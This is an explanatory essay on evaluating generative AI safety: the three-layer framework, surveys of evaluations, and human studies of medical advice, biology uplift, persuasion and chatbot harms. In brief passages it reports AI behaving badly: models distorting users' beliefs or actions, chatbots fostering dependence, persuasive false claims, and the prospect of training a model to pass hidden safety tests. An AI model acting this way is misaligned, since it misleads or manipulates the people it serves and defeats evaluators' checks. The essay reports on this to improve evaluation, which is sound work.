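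The comparison with engineering has a weak point. By Leveson's definition, something fails only if it falls short of a requirement that someone has set or assumed. The lander's software had written requirements, but a general-purpose chatbot has hardly any for most of what people ask it, so evaluators often cannot tell whether a part failed or whether working parts combined badly. That is a good reason to study the whole system, but it also leaves AI evaluators with fewer requirements to test against than aerospace engineers have.

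Weidinger and colleagues also adopt Leveson's principle without her procedure. She developed a technique called STPA, in which analysts identify potentially hazardous control actions and then work out how each could come about. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) describes an attempt to apply STPA, along with an older method that lists the ways parts can fail, to text-to-image systems. The attempt was a proof of concept, and nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The three-layer framework shows evaluators where to look for dangerous interactions but has no comparable steps for finding them.

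### The target, methods and evaluators of each layer

At the capability layer, evaluators study the technology in isolation. Most look at a model's outputs, but they can also examine its training data, the filters that block some outputs, or the energy it uses to produce an answer. The main methods are benchmarks, human annotation (in which people rate outputs against set criteria) and adversarial testing, or red teaming (in which people or programs try to make the system misbehave). Weidinger and colleagues see good reasons for independent auditors to do this work, but consider AI developers best placed to do it because they know and control what they are building.

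At the human-interaction layer, evaluators study what happens when people use the system. They may examine whether it works for its users, works equally well for different groups, or has side effects such as overreliance. They can also measure how well a person and a system perform together, or study harm to the workers who label disturbing outputs. The methods are behavioural experiments, user research such as interviews and usability tests, and passive monitoring of how people use a product. The companies that build applications are best placed to do these evaluations. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary for a general audience, also names designated public authorities.

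Evaluations at the human-interaction layer always need human participants, but not every evaluation that involves people belongs there. For example, a study in which annotators rate a model's answers for offensiveness belongs to the capability layer, because it evaluates the answers. Interviewing the same annotators about how the job affects them belongs to the human-interaction layer.

Evaluation at the systemic-impact layer targets a larger system that contains the AI, from a single hospital to a national labour market. Some effects appear only at scale, as when many people rely on the same model and their work becomes more alike. Others are too small to detect in any one user but add up across a population. Evaluators can use pilot studies, staged releases, impact assessments, forecasts or simulations. Weidinger and colleagues think that governments, civic groups and other third parties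 are often best placed to do this work because they know the affected field and can take a long-term view.

Under this division of labour, third parties should study effects on society, but they often need data about how people use a product, which the company selling it holds. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that this puts application developers in a key position at the systemic-impact layer too. Whether third parties are "best placed" to evaluate these effects therefore depends partly on whether the company gives them access to the data.

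The boundaries between the layers are gradual. If a tester spends an afternoon getting dangerous instructions out of a model, the instructions are evidence about the model's capabilities, while the difficulty of getting them is evidence of how hard a malicious user would find it. Influence also runs inwards from society to the model, for example when developers train a model on the judgements of annotators from a narrow range of backgrounds.

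Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the layers or put them in a fixed order, and evaluators can work on all three at once, even before release. They can check training data, run experiments on why people trust machines, and study how a comparable technology affected employment. But they can measure a new system's actual effects on society only after people start using it.

### Misinformation at each layer

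In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. The incident required a system that could make a convincing image, people who believed it, and newsrooms that repeated it. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their main worked example. Because the concept is so broad, they break it into narrower ones and decide how to measure each separately.

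The capability layer starts with factuality, and the observable is how often a system's statements are true. One way to measure this is a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which records how often a model repeats falsehoods that it could have learned from human writing. Annotators can also check statements against a reference work or count how many answers an identifiable source supports, though that count doesn't measure whether the source is reliable.

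Few people would mistake a video of a cat scuba diving for a real event, so Weidinger and colleagues add the concept of credibility to account for whether false content is likely to mislead. Evaluators can observe credibility as realism, using people's ratings or automated scores that compare generated images with real ones. Critics have found that some of these scores match human perception poorly. Realism scores also do not help identify a common kind of misinformation, in which a genuine photograph is used to support a false claim. Another concept is societal relevance, for which journalists and fact-checkers could draw up criteria to identify outputs that would do particular damage if false, such as a video of police brutality just before an election.

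The human-interaction layer covers deception and persuasion. To test deception, experimenters show people a mixture of material and observe whether they can tell which items are AI-generated and which are false. These are different abilities, because someone can read an accurate news report without realising that a model wrote it and still not acquire a false belief about the news. A study that tests only whether people can spot AI-generated text is therefore weak evidence about misinformation.

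Evaluators measure persuasion as a change in belief or behaviour, usually with an experiment that tests whether people's views shift after exposure to a system's outputs. Evaluators also need to check whether people stop believing things that are true. For example, some research suggests that labelling certain items as fake makes the unlabelled ones seem more accurate, so an experiment that measured only belief in the labelled items could make a harmful label look successful.

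The systemic-impact layer includes concepts such as public trust in media and information, which researchers can track across a population, and the prevalence of synthetic content. An earlier study measured fake news using nationally representative samples of what Americans consumed on phones, computers and television, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest doing the same for false AI-generated material. Other researchers compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, between places with more and less access to a generative AI system. A decline in trust or activity alone could have many causes, and this kind of comparison can help separate the effect of AI from the others.

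The example also shows how loosely some evaluations fit their layer. Weidinger and colleagues discuss watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, under systemic impact, but an engineer can test whether a watermark survives cropping without studying society. The loose fit matters to anyone counting the evaluations at each layer, though hardly to someone planning a study.

### Numbers and interpretation at every layer

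Each layer describes what an evaluator studies, not what kind of evidence the study produces, so benchmarks are not limited to studying models, nor interviews to studying society. The examples below come from the appendix to Weidinger and colleagues' paper.

| Layer | Quantitative evidence | Qualitative evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The proportion of TruthfulQA questions that a model answers falsely | Researchers probe a model about eating disorders without a fixed script and look for patterns in its replies |
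| Human interaction | An experiment measures how far AI-written text shifts people's views on policy | People think aloud while they use an application, or describe their experience in an interview |
| Systemic impact | Researchers compare activity on Stack Overflow in places with different levels of access to AI | Researchers observe a police force and describe how an AI system amplified unfair discrimination there |

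The police system was not generative AI, but the same method would work for a chatbot in a benefits office.

Each cell can supply evidence that its neighbour cannot. The Stack Overflow comparison can measure a change in activity, but it would not explain why a programmer stopped posting. Watching a police force at work can reveal how officers come to rely on a system's output, but not how many other forces do the same. A developer who has run a large experiment on users therefore still lacks qualitative evidence at that layer, just as one who has interviewed 20 users still lacks quantitative evidence. The framework does not require evidence in every cell, and gathering it all would be a waste of effort for a low-risk product.

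### What evaluators had built by 2023

Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed safety evaluations. They included every evaluation known to their group of co-authors and reviewers up to 10 October 2023, provided that the publication reported results from a generative AI system. They defined an evaluation as either a set of inputs with a metric or the application of a method such as red teaming or a user study. Of the evaluations they found, 85.6% were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human-interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic-impact layer, according to Weidinger and Isaac.

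That is about six capability evaluations for every one at the other two layers combined, too large a gap for a few doubtful classifications to explain. The split doesn't show how researchers divided their time or how much they learned, because a benchmark that runs in an afternoon and a year of fieldwork each count as one evaluation. The second condition excluded both research on older kinds of AI, including the police study, and benchmarks that nobody had yet run on a generative system, so it could have shifted the percentages in either direction.

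The survey also found that three quarters of the evaluations dealt with text. Only four dealt with audio and none with video, although systems that produced convincing speech and music already existed. Where evaluations were plentiful, they tended to repeat one another. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 17% tested for associations between occupations and two genders, while religion, disability, age and social class received much less attention.

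Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) expanded the review in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, with a more systematic search of academic databases, citations, policy organisations' websites and developers' documentation. They also invited submissions through a public form. They found more than 200 evaluations in English-language work published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. Again, most were about model outputs and few were about people or institutions, though the upper layers were better represented for some risks, such as economic and environmental harm and threats to people's autonomy.

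This confirmation is weaker than it might seem, because the two teams largely overlapped, as did the periods they covered. Rauh and colleagues also did not check the quality of the evaluations they included, so a long list of evaluations for a risk does not mean that anyone can measure it well. Both surveys are now dated, but their explanations of the imbalance remain useful. Developers favour methods they already know, and the safety results published with a new model are mostly capability results. Outsiders can easily test a model through a public interface but usually cannot inspect its training data or filters.

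### When the layers disagree

Weidinger and colleagues write that combining results from all three layers gives a comprehensive evaluation, but they do not explain how to combine results that conflict. Suppose chatbot A gives false answers 2% of the time and its users believe 80% of them, while chatbot B gives false answers 5% of the time and its more wary users believe 20% of them. Chatbot A looks better in a capability test, but it misleads its users in 16 of every 1,000 answers (0.02 × 0.8), compared with 10 for chatbot B (0.05 × 0.2).

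An evaluator can multiply these figures because they describe successive steps towards a single harm. Multiplication isn't enough when there is more than one kind of harm. The wary users of chatbot B, for example, may also reject half of its true answers, which would be 475 of every 1,000 answers. Disbelief in true information is also a harm, as noted in the misinformation example. Somebody then has to decide how many rejected true answers are as bad as one false belief, and measurement at any layer can't settle that.

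Weidinger and colleagues describe capability results as a proxy for the harm that people actually experience, which comes near to saying that we should trust the evidence closest to the harm. But they also warn that small experiments can miss small effects, and that evidence about society may come too late to be useful. A study in which 100 volunteers came to no harm is a poor reason to ignore the fact that a model readily gives out dangerous instructions.

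The framework draws on Leveson's argument about interactions, but it allows separate teams to evaluate separate layers at the same time. Each team could then report that its own layer looks fine without anyone having studied how a feature of the model combines with a habit of its users and a deadline at the company that employs them. That would repeat the mistake behind the loss of the Mars Polar Lander on a larger scale. Weidinger and colleagues stress that the layers affect one another, so they would presumably agree that this is a risk, but an organisation that adopts the framework would have to make somebody responsible for studying those effects.

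Some later work has taken up the three layers, including CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks* and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), on disagreement among human annotators. This suggests that people find the layers useful for sorting evaluations, but it doesn't show that using them uncovers more harm. A fair test would have two teams assess the same product before release, with only one using the framework, and then compare their predictions with later complaints and incidents.

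*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes a different scheme with five layers, covering organisational concerns as well as technical and human ones. It describes these layers as a structured prompt for audits and deployment reviews, not a substitute for field-specific evaluation. That description would also fit the three-layer framework.

### Deciding what counts and how much is acceptable

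The framework sets no thresholds for acceptable results, so a developer could find problems at all three layers and release the system without violating the framework. Weidinger and colleagues leave thresholds out on purpose, partly because the right threshold depends on the application. For example, the acceptable rate of factual errors should be lower for an application that delivers news than for one that helps people write fiction. The researchers also think a threshold is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a fair deliberation that includes the people affected.

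Among safety engineers, Dulac and colleagues similarly argue that engineers can inform decisions about how much risk is acceptable but cannot settle them, because the answers depend on moral and political judgements. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* criticises schemes that do set thresholds. It discusses AI Safety Levels, which are tiers that link a model's dangerous capabilities to required precautions, and argues that specific numerical thresholds lack rigorous justification.

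Weidinger and colleagues nevertheless insist that evaluations must have real consequences, and that organisations must be able to delay a release or suspend a system already in use. Without a threshold, or an agreed process for setting one, it is hard for organisations to know when to do so.

The choice of what to measure is just as open to dispute. The framework begins with six broad areas of harm, from misinformation to environmental damage, but evaluators still have to decide what to measure for each one, and early choices can last a long time. The benchmarks Winogender and WinoBias began as tests of whether a program could work out which person a pronoun refers to. Because they involve gender and occupation, developers began to use them as general tests of bias in language models. Later evaluators also measured bias in image generators through gender and occupation, even when writing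 new tests from scratch, so a narrow choice that made sense for pronouns became a common definition of social bias.

Weidinger and colleagues say that no evaluation is neutral. They recommend that evaluators document their choices, invite a wider range of people to help make them, and revise them over time. But wider participation takes up people's time, and some communities may not want evaluators to study them, especially if inclusion means surveillance. Sorting people by ethnicity or sexual orientation to check that a system treats them equally can also invade their privacy or force fluid identities into fixed categories. Weidinger and colleagues offer no general rule for when broadening an evaluation is worth the possible harm.

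An alternative is to organise evaluation by kind of harm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published an overview of one such framework, whose categories include bias, privacy and environmental impact. Sorting by harm makes it easier to notice when nobody has evaluated privacy, but harder to notice when every privacy evaluation covers only the model. The two approaches work well together, and Weidinger and colleagues' own survey sorts evaluations by both layer and area of harm.

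### What evaluation will miss, and what realism costs

Weidinger and colleagues call an evaluation across all three layers "comprehensive", but they also say that some harms will always escape evaluation. These claims are compatible only if "comprehensive" means examining every kind of target rather than finding every harm. People can use a general-purpose system in more ways than anyone can list, some failures affect only a particular group in a particular setting, and some harms are hard to trace even after they occur.

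Their partial answer is to imagine specific uses, starting with the riskiest, and follow a user step by step through each. Developers can do this before release, but people often use products in ways nobody intended. For those uses, Weidinger and colleagues rely on measures beyond evaluation, including monitoring after release, records of incidents, quick ways for people to report harm, and systems that developers can easily change. This is sensible, but much of the protection then depends on institutions that the framework does not describe.

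Evaluators have limited money and time even for the harms they could study. Weidinger and colleagues describe a "realism trade-off" between the cost of an evaluation and the accuracy of its results. Methods range from long studies of how people use a system in one particular place, which are slow and expensive but close to real life, to automated tests, which leave out most of the context but give developers the frequent results they want while they build a model.

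The trade-off also exists within a layer. In a controlled laboratory experiment, researchers can isolate the cause of an effect, but participants may not behave as they would at home. Observing real users avoids that problem but makes causes harder to establish. Moving from the capability layer to the human-interaction layer therefore does not guarantee realism. An artificial task given to paid participants may resemble ordinary use less than a benchmark built from real conversations.

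Timing makes the choice harder. Weidinger and colleagues cite Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that an earlier evaluation can do more to shape a technology but has less accurate information to work from. The dilemma is less severe for software because developers can update it after release. But updates also make slow studies go out of date. GPT-5's results on one sycophancy test reversed within about two months, so a year-long study of its users might describe a product that no longer exists.

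Weidinger and colleagues recommend using a mixture of methods repeatedly throughout a system's life. They also want the tests that assure the public of a system's safety to be separate from those that developers use to improve it, and hidden from developers so that nobody can train a model to pass them. They do not say how to divide a limited budget. It would be reasonable to spend most of it on the slow studies whose findings are likely to outlast a single model. For example, how people decide whether to trust a confident answer probably changes more slowly than a particular chatbot's error rate.

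## What do studies of people using AI show that model tests do not?

A model's answer usually leads to harm only through a person, who has to ask for it, understand it and decide what to do. Weidinger and colleagues define evaluation at the human-interaction layer as studying that person as well as the system. In such studies, models that did well on medical questions did not detectably help members of the public decide what to do about a set of symptoms, while other models changed people's minds more than champion debaters could.

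### Experiments, user tests and monitoring

In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people either to use the system or to join a control group that does not. This makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the system is the likely cause of any difference in results larger than chance would explain. The meaning of that difference depends on what the control group does instead. Almost any health chatbot would look useful compared with no help at all. Comparing it with searching the web is a harder test and more informative for a health service.

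Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds: changes in beliefs or feelings, what people do during a conversation (such as how many questions they ask), what they do afterwards (such as following the advice), and the quality of what the person and the model produce together. Satisfaction surveys are easy to run, but Naveed and Fain's experiment showed that users can be satisfied even when the model has not served them well.

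In user testing, researchers watch a few people attempt realistic tasks and note where they go wrong. The purpose is to find problems, so the test needs no control group. One person misreading a warning is enough to show that people can misread it. A user test cannot show how many people would misread it, or whether people would do better at the tasks without the system.

Monitoring records what people do with a product once they have it. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers all 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker, between late January and early August 2025. Nobody had to recruit these users or invent their symptoms. But the users chose between a structured questionnaire and a chat interface built on a language model, so if chat users were more inclined to see a doctor, the chat might have persuaded them, or worried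 people might have preferred to chat. The records also stop at what users said they intended to do, which may differ from what they did.

### A trial of medical advice

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) tested whether this knowledge reaches the public. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers discussed earlier.) The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and registered their design and main analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

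Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

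The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a participant in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone recommends the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did not differ significantly from the control group in choosing a course of action, but they were significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence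 interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people using models named a relevant condition, that ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did. The paper's abstract understates this difference by describing people using the models as "no better than the control group".

The conversations show that information was lost at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario, which suggests that participants had not passed on everything that mattered. About half of the relevant information that did come up was then missing from participants' final answers. Choosing was hard, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models'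 suggestions at random.

The scoring may explain part of the gap between models and people. A response counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But the same rule applied to the control group, so the scoring does not explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people without one.

To understand the failures, Bean's team read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. One participant seems to have withheld information on purpose, to test the model's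 suggestions against it.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor detail, in one case a mention of Saudi Arabia. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Thirty conversations are too few to show how common each fault is, but they show that better medical knowledge would not have fixed most of them.

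MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, did not predict these failures. The researchers took 236 of its questions about the same conditions and compared each model's score with its users' results. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the model scored higher on the exam questions than its users did on the scenarios. That gap is hard to interpret, since picking from a list is easier than naming a condition unprompted. The stronger evidence is that the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated, so a high exam score for a topic did not mean that users would do well on it. With ten scenarios per model, the study could have missed a weak relationship.

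The trial was also only partly realistic. The participants were not ill or frightened, and each received £2.25 however carefully they chose. Someone with a real headache has a better reason to keep asking questions but may think less clearly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that benchmarks start from a well-described case, whereas patients often play down their symptoms or have a vague or mistaken idea of what is wrong. The trial's participants had a clear written account to draw on, so real patients might do worse in this respect.

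The models were also old by the time the results appeared. Bean's team collected its data between August and October 2024, and several generations of models have followed. The team expects newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but is unsure whether people using them would benefit.

Much of the later evidence comes from testing models alone. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compares 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best reached 78% accuracy, and newer models brought no overall improvement. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that health chatbots appear to fail partly because of how evaluators phrase the test, but that study had no human participants either. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, ran a randomised trial of a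 newer system, but they designed it for primary care with a community's help, so the trial cannot establish how people fare with a general-purpose chatbot.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biosecurity experts worry that people will get too much help from models, rather than too little as in the medical trial. By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, including the Virology Capabilities Test. These results raised the fear that models could teach beginners to make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

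For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had objectives and equipment but no instructions. Seventy-six could use the web with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 could use the web and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers had picked these models for their high benchmark scores and arranged access without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

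The main outcome was success on all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models achieved it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models may still have had an effect. Only nine people succeeded in the trial, and two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong's team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. Given the web group's 6.6% success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

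The team then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, is 0.74 to 2.62. Other results also suggest some benefit. The group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the web group (p = 0.059). These results are not independent, because the same people did all the tasks and had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones. The team also chose the combined analysis after the trial, when it knew how few people had finished. A larger trial would be needed to confirm the benefit.

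Which end of the interval matters depends on the decision. A university that wants to teach with models would need good evidence that the ratio is above 1. A government worried about biological weapons would look at the upper end, because more than doubling the number of beginners who can do such work might be serious even if the best estimate is modest.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast with the benchmarks. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Novices may also fail to use everything a model can do. In the study, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture for analysis. Laboratory work also depends partly on skills that are easier to show than to describe, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Not all the problems came from the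 participants, since the models often gave incorrect technical details on one task.

The trial is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. Its participants had four hours of training in using language models, and a determined person with more practice and a 2026 model might get much further.

### Stronger effects than expected

Some studies of people show AI to be powerful. A 2023 meta-analysis found AI systems no more persuasive than humans on average. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations, in which current models were more persuasive than every kind of human persuader tested.

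In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting by text for about 14 minutes with a person or a model. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics, so chatting with an AI or answering the same question twice could not explain the results. The human persuaders included the top tenth or so of a four-round persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Many of them could win up to £1,000.

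| Human persuaders | Average shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

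Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver. An evaluator who compared single messages of equal length might have concluded that models and champion debaters were about equally persuasive. The experiment's format also contributed, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste in prepared answers might do better.

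The accuracy of claims mattered less for persuasion than their quantity. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong (a correlation of 0.05). User complaints would therefore probably be too few for a company to rely on them to detect a misleading chatbot.

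Changing an opinion on a scale costs participants nothing, so the fourth experiment gave them a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased them by 6.6 pence.

The timing of the measurement affected the results as much as the choice of outcome. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered about their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A small shift that lasts for months could still matter in a close election, but using the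 immediate result to estimate the AI's lasting influence would overstate it by a factor of nearly seven.

The participants had also volunteered to have a long conversation with a stranger for money. The AI's lead was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, including groups defined by age and politics. But every subgroup consisted of people willing to take part, so these results cannot show how the AI would do with people who would quit after the first message.

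### Harms that build up over many conversations

Most of these conversations lasted a few minutes. Ibrahim and colleagues focus on harms that can develop over weeks or months, when people come to depend on a chatbot, let it make their decisions or treat it as a close friend. They call these interaction harms and give two reasons why tests of single replies miss them.

First, replies that are harmless on their own can add up to harm. Few people would object if a companion chatbot once told a lonely user that it would always be there, but a user who hears this every evening for three months may stop calling friends. Second, some behaviour appears only after several turns. Ibrahim's team cites evidence that models are more likely to express feelings or a sense of self later in a conversation than in their first reply.

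Evaluators would find both patterns in longer test conversations, but they still would not learn how the patterns affect users. A grader can classify a reply as warm or manipulative without knowing whether the user became dependent or changed a decision. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore want evaluators to specify how they suspect a model's behaviour affects its users, then vary the behaviour and measure the effect. To study dependence, researchers could randomly assign people to a warmer or a more neutral version of a chatbot, then track over several months how much time they spend with friends.

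They also object to testing for a single "universal" user. Models adapt to the person they seem to be talking to, and some studies have found that how often models refuse dangerous requests depends on the user's apparent identity. An average across all users could hide serious harm to a few, such as teenagers or people in a mental health crisis.

Such studies are hard to run. Most platforms for online experiments support only single sessions. Researchers also cannot ethically expose people to a chatbot to see whether it makes them ill, so they may have to stop early or settle for milder outcomes. But a one-day study would have missed how participants' opinions changed in the laboratory trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with language models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without came to believe more strongly that models would have helped.

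Ibrahim and colleagues argue for a kind of evaluation but do not measure how common these harms are. Researchers can study that using records of real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values or judgement, and for signs that this had happened.

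About one conversation in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Signs that the user's beliefs had actually become distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would amount to 48,000 and 18,000 conversations. The problems were unevenly spread. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried little risk, so a random sample of conversations for human review would contain a lot of harmless code.

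Figures this small depend heavily on how accurately the researchers classify conversations. The rate for distorted beliefs corresponds to about 720 conversations out of 1.5 million. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce about 750 false alarms, enough to account for all of them. The published confidence interval, 0.045% to 0.052%, does not reflect such errors. The researchers could also have missed many cases, because a user who closes the chat and then acts on bad advice leaves no sign of it in the log.

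A rate per conversation also does not show how many people are affected, since a few heavy users could account for most cases. Without a control group, researchers cannot tell whether the chatbot distorted a user's belief or the belief was already distorted. They can learn more by linking logs to surveys of the same people over time. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study of emotional well-being among ChatGPT users that did this. Outsiders can rarely use this method because companies have privacy and commercial reasons not to share their logs.

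### Can simulated users replace people?

Recruiting people takes time, so many evaluators now use a second language model to play the user. This costs little, allows thousands of conversations and puts nobody at risk. It works only if the simulated users make mistakes where real users do.

In the medical trial, simulated patients did not behave like the human participants. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model playing the patient, holding ten conversations for each combination of scenario and medical model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, far better than the human participants. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

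Simulated patients who succeed more often than real people could still be useful if they did worse on the same scenarios. The relationship was weak for choosing a course of action. Where simulated patients did ten percentage points better, real people did only two or three points better. There was no relationship for naming conditions. The researchers added this comparison after registering the trial and tried only one way of simulating patients, so a better simulation might have matched real people more closely. But the result is consistent with the transcripts, in which many people failed because they left out symptoms or ignored good suggestions. A model that plays a patient is probably too thorough to do either as often.

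*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks from τ-Bench, a popular benchmark for agents. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones, so evaluators could not correct the scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

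Some evidence also favours simulation. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark of how human-like simulated users are, describes earlier work in which simulated users ranked AI assistants in much the same order as human judges did. That work covered two narrow tasks, mathematics tutoring and writing documents. Ranking assistants is easier than predicting how often their users will fail, but a developer choosing between two drafts of a product may need only the ranking. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) presents its method as support for early design decisions, "not a replacement for human studies".

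Ibrahim and colleagues see a stronger case for simulation where experiments on people would be unethical, such as testing how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. But simulations are hardest to check for the groups that are least safe to study, and the dialect results suggest that accuracy for one group does not carry over to another. Researchers could partly check a simulation by comparing its conversations with real logs from the same group, if a company allowed it.

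A safer way to save money is to study people first and then build a cheap test from the results. In the persuasion experiments, the average number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. A developer could count the claims a new model makes as an early warning. Someone would still have to repeat the human experiment occasionally, because 13 groups is a small sample and a later model might persuade people differently.

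### Are human studies too slow and too small?

Most of the delay in the medical trial came after the experiment, which weakens developers' frequent objection that a trial's subject is obsolete by the time the trial is finished. Collecting the data took under eight weeks. The team submitted its paper about seven months later, and the journal accepted it more than five months after that. Payments to the final 1,298 participants came to about £2,900, not counting staff, software or replacements for people affected by technical faults. A company could afford to run a similar trial before releasing a health product.

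The persuasion experiments were published faster. They ended in mid-May 2026, included models released that year, and were public in June. Trials of physical skills take too much work to repeat for every new model. The 153 novices spent a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, which produced only nine successes on the main outcome.

The objection about sample size is stronger when harm is rare. The medical trial collected 1,800 responses from people using a model. If something went seriously wrong in 0.048% of conversations, the rate of distorted beliefs on Claude.ai, the researchers would expect to see it about once and could not tell it from chance. A trial ten times larger would not help much. Monitoring is better suited to harms this rare, but it counts them only after people have been exposed to them.

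An old trial can also show what to test in a new model. Newer models may no longer give the muddled emergency numbers that one model gave in 2024, but people probably still leave out symptoms they don't know are important. A good doctor asks about such symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* applies this idea in a test of models alone, which checks whether they ask the key questions before giving advice and whether they correct a patient's unsafe plan.

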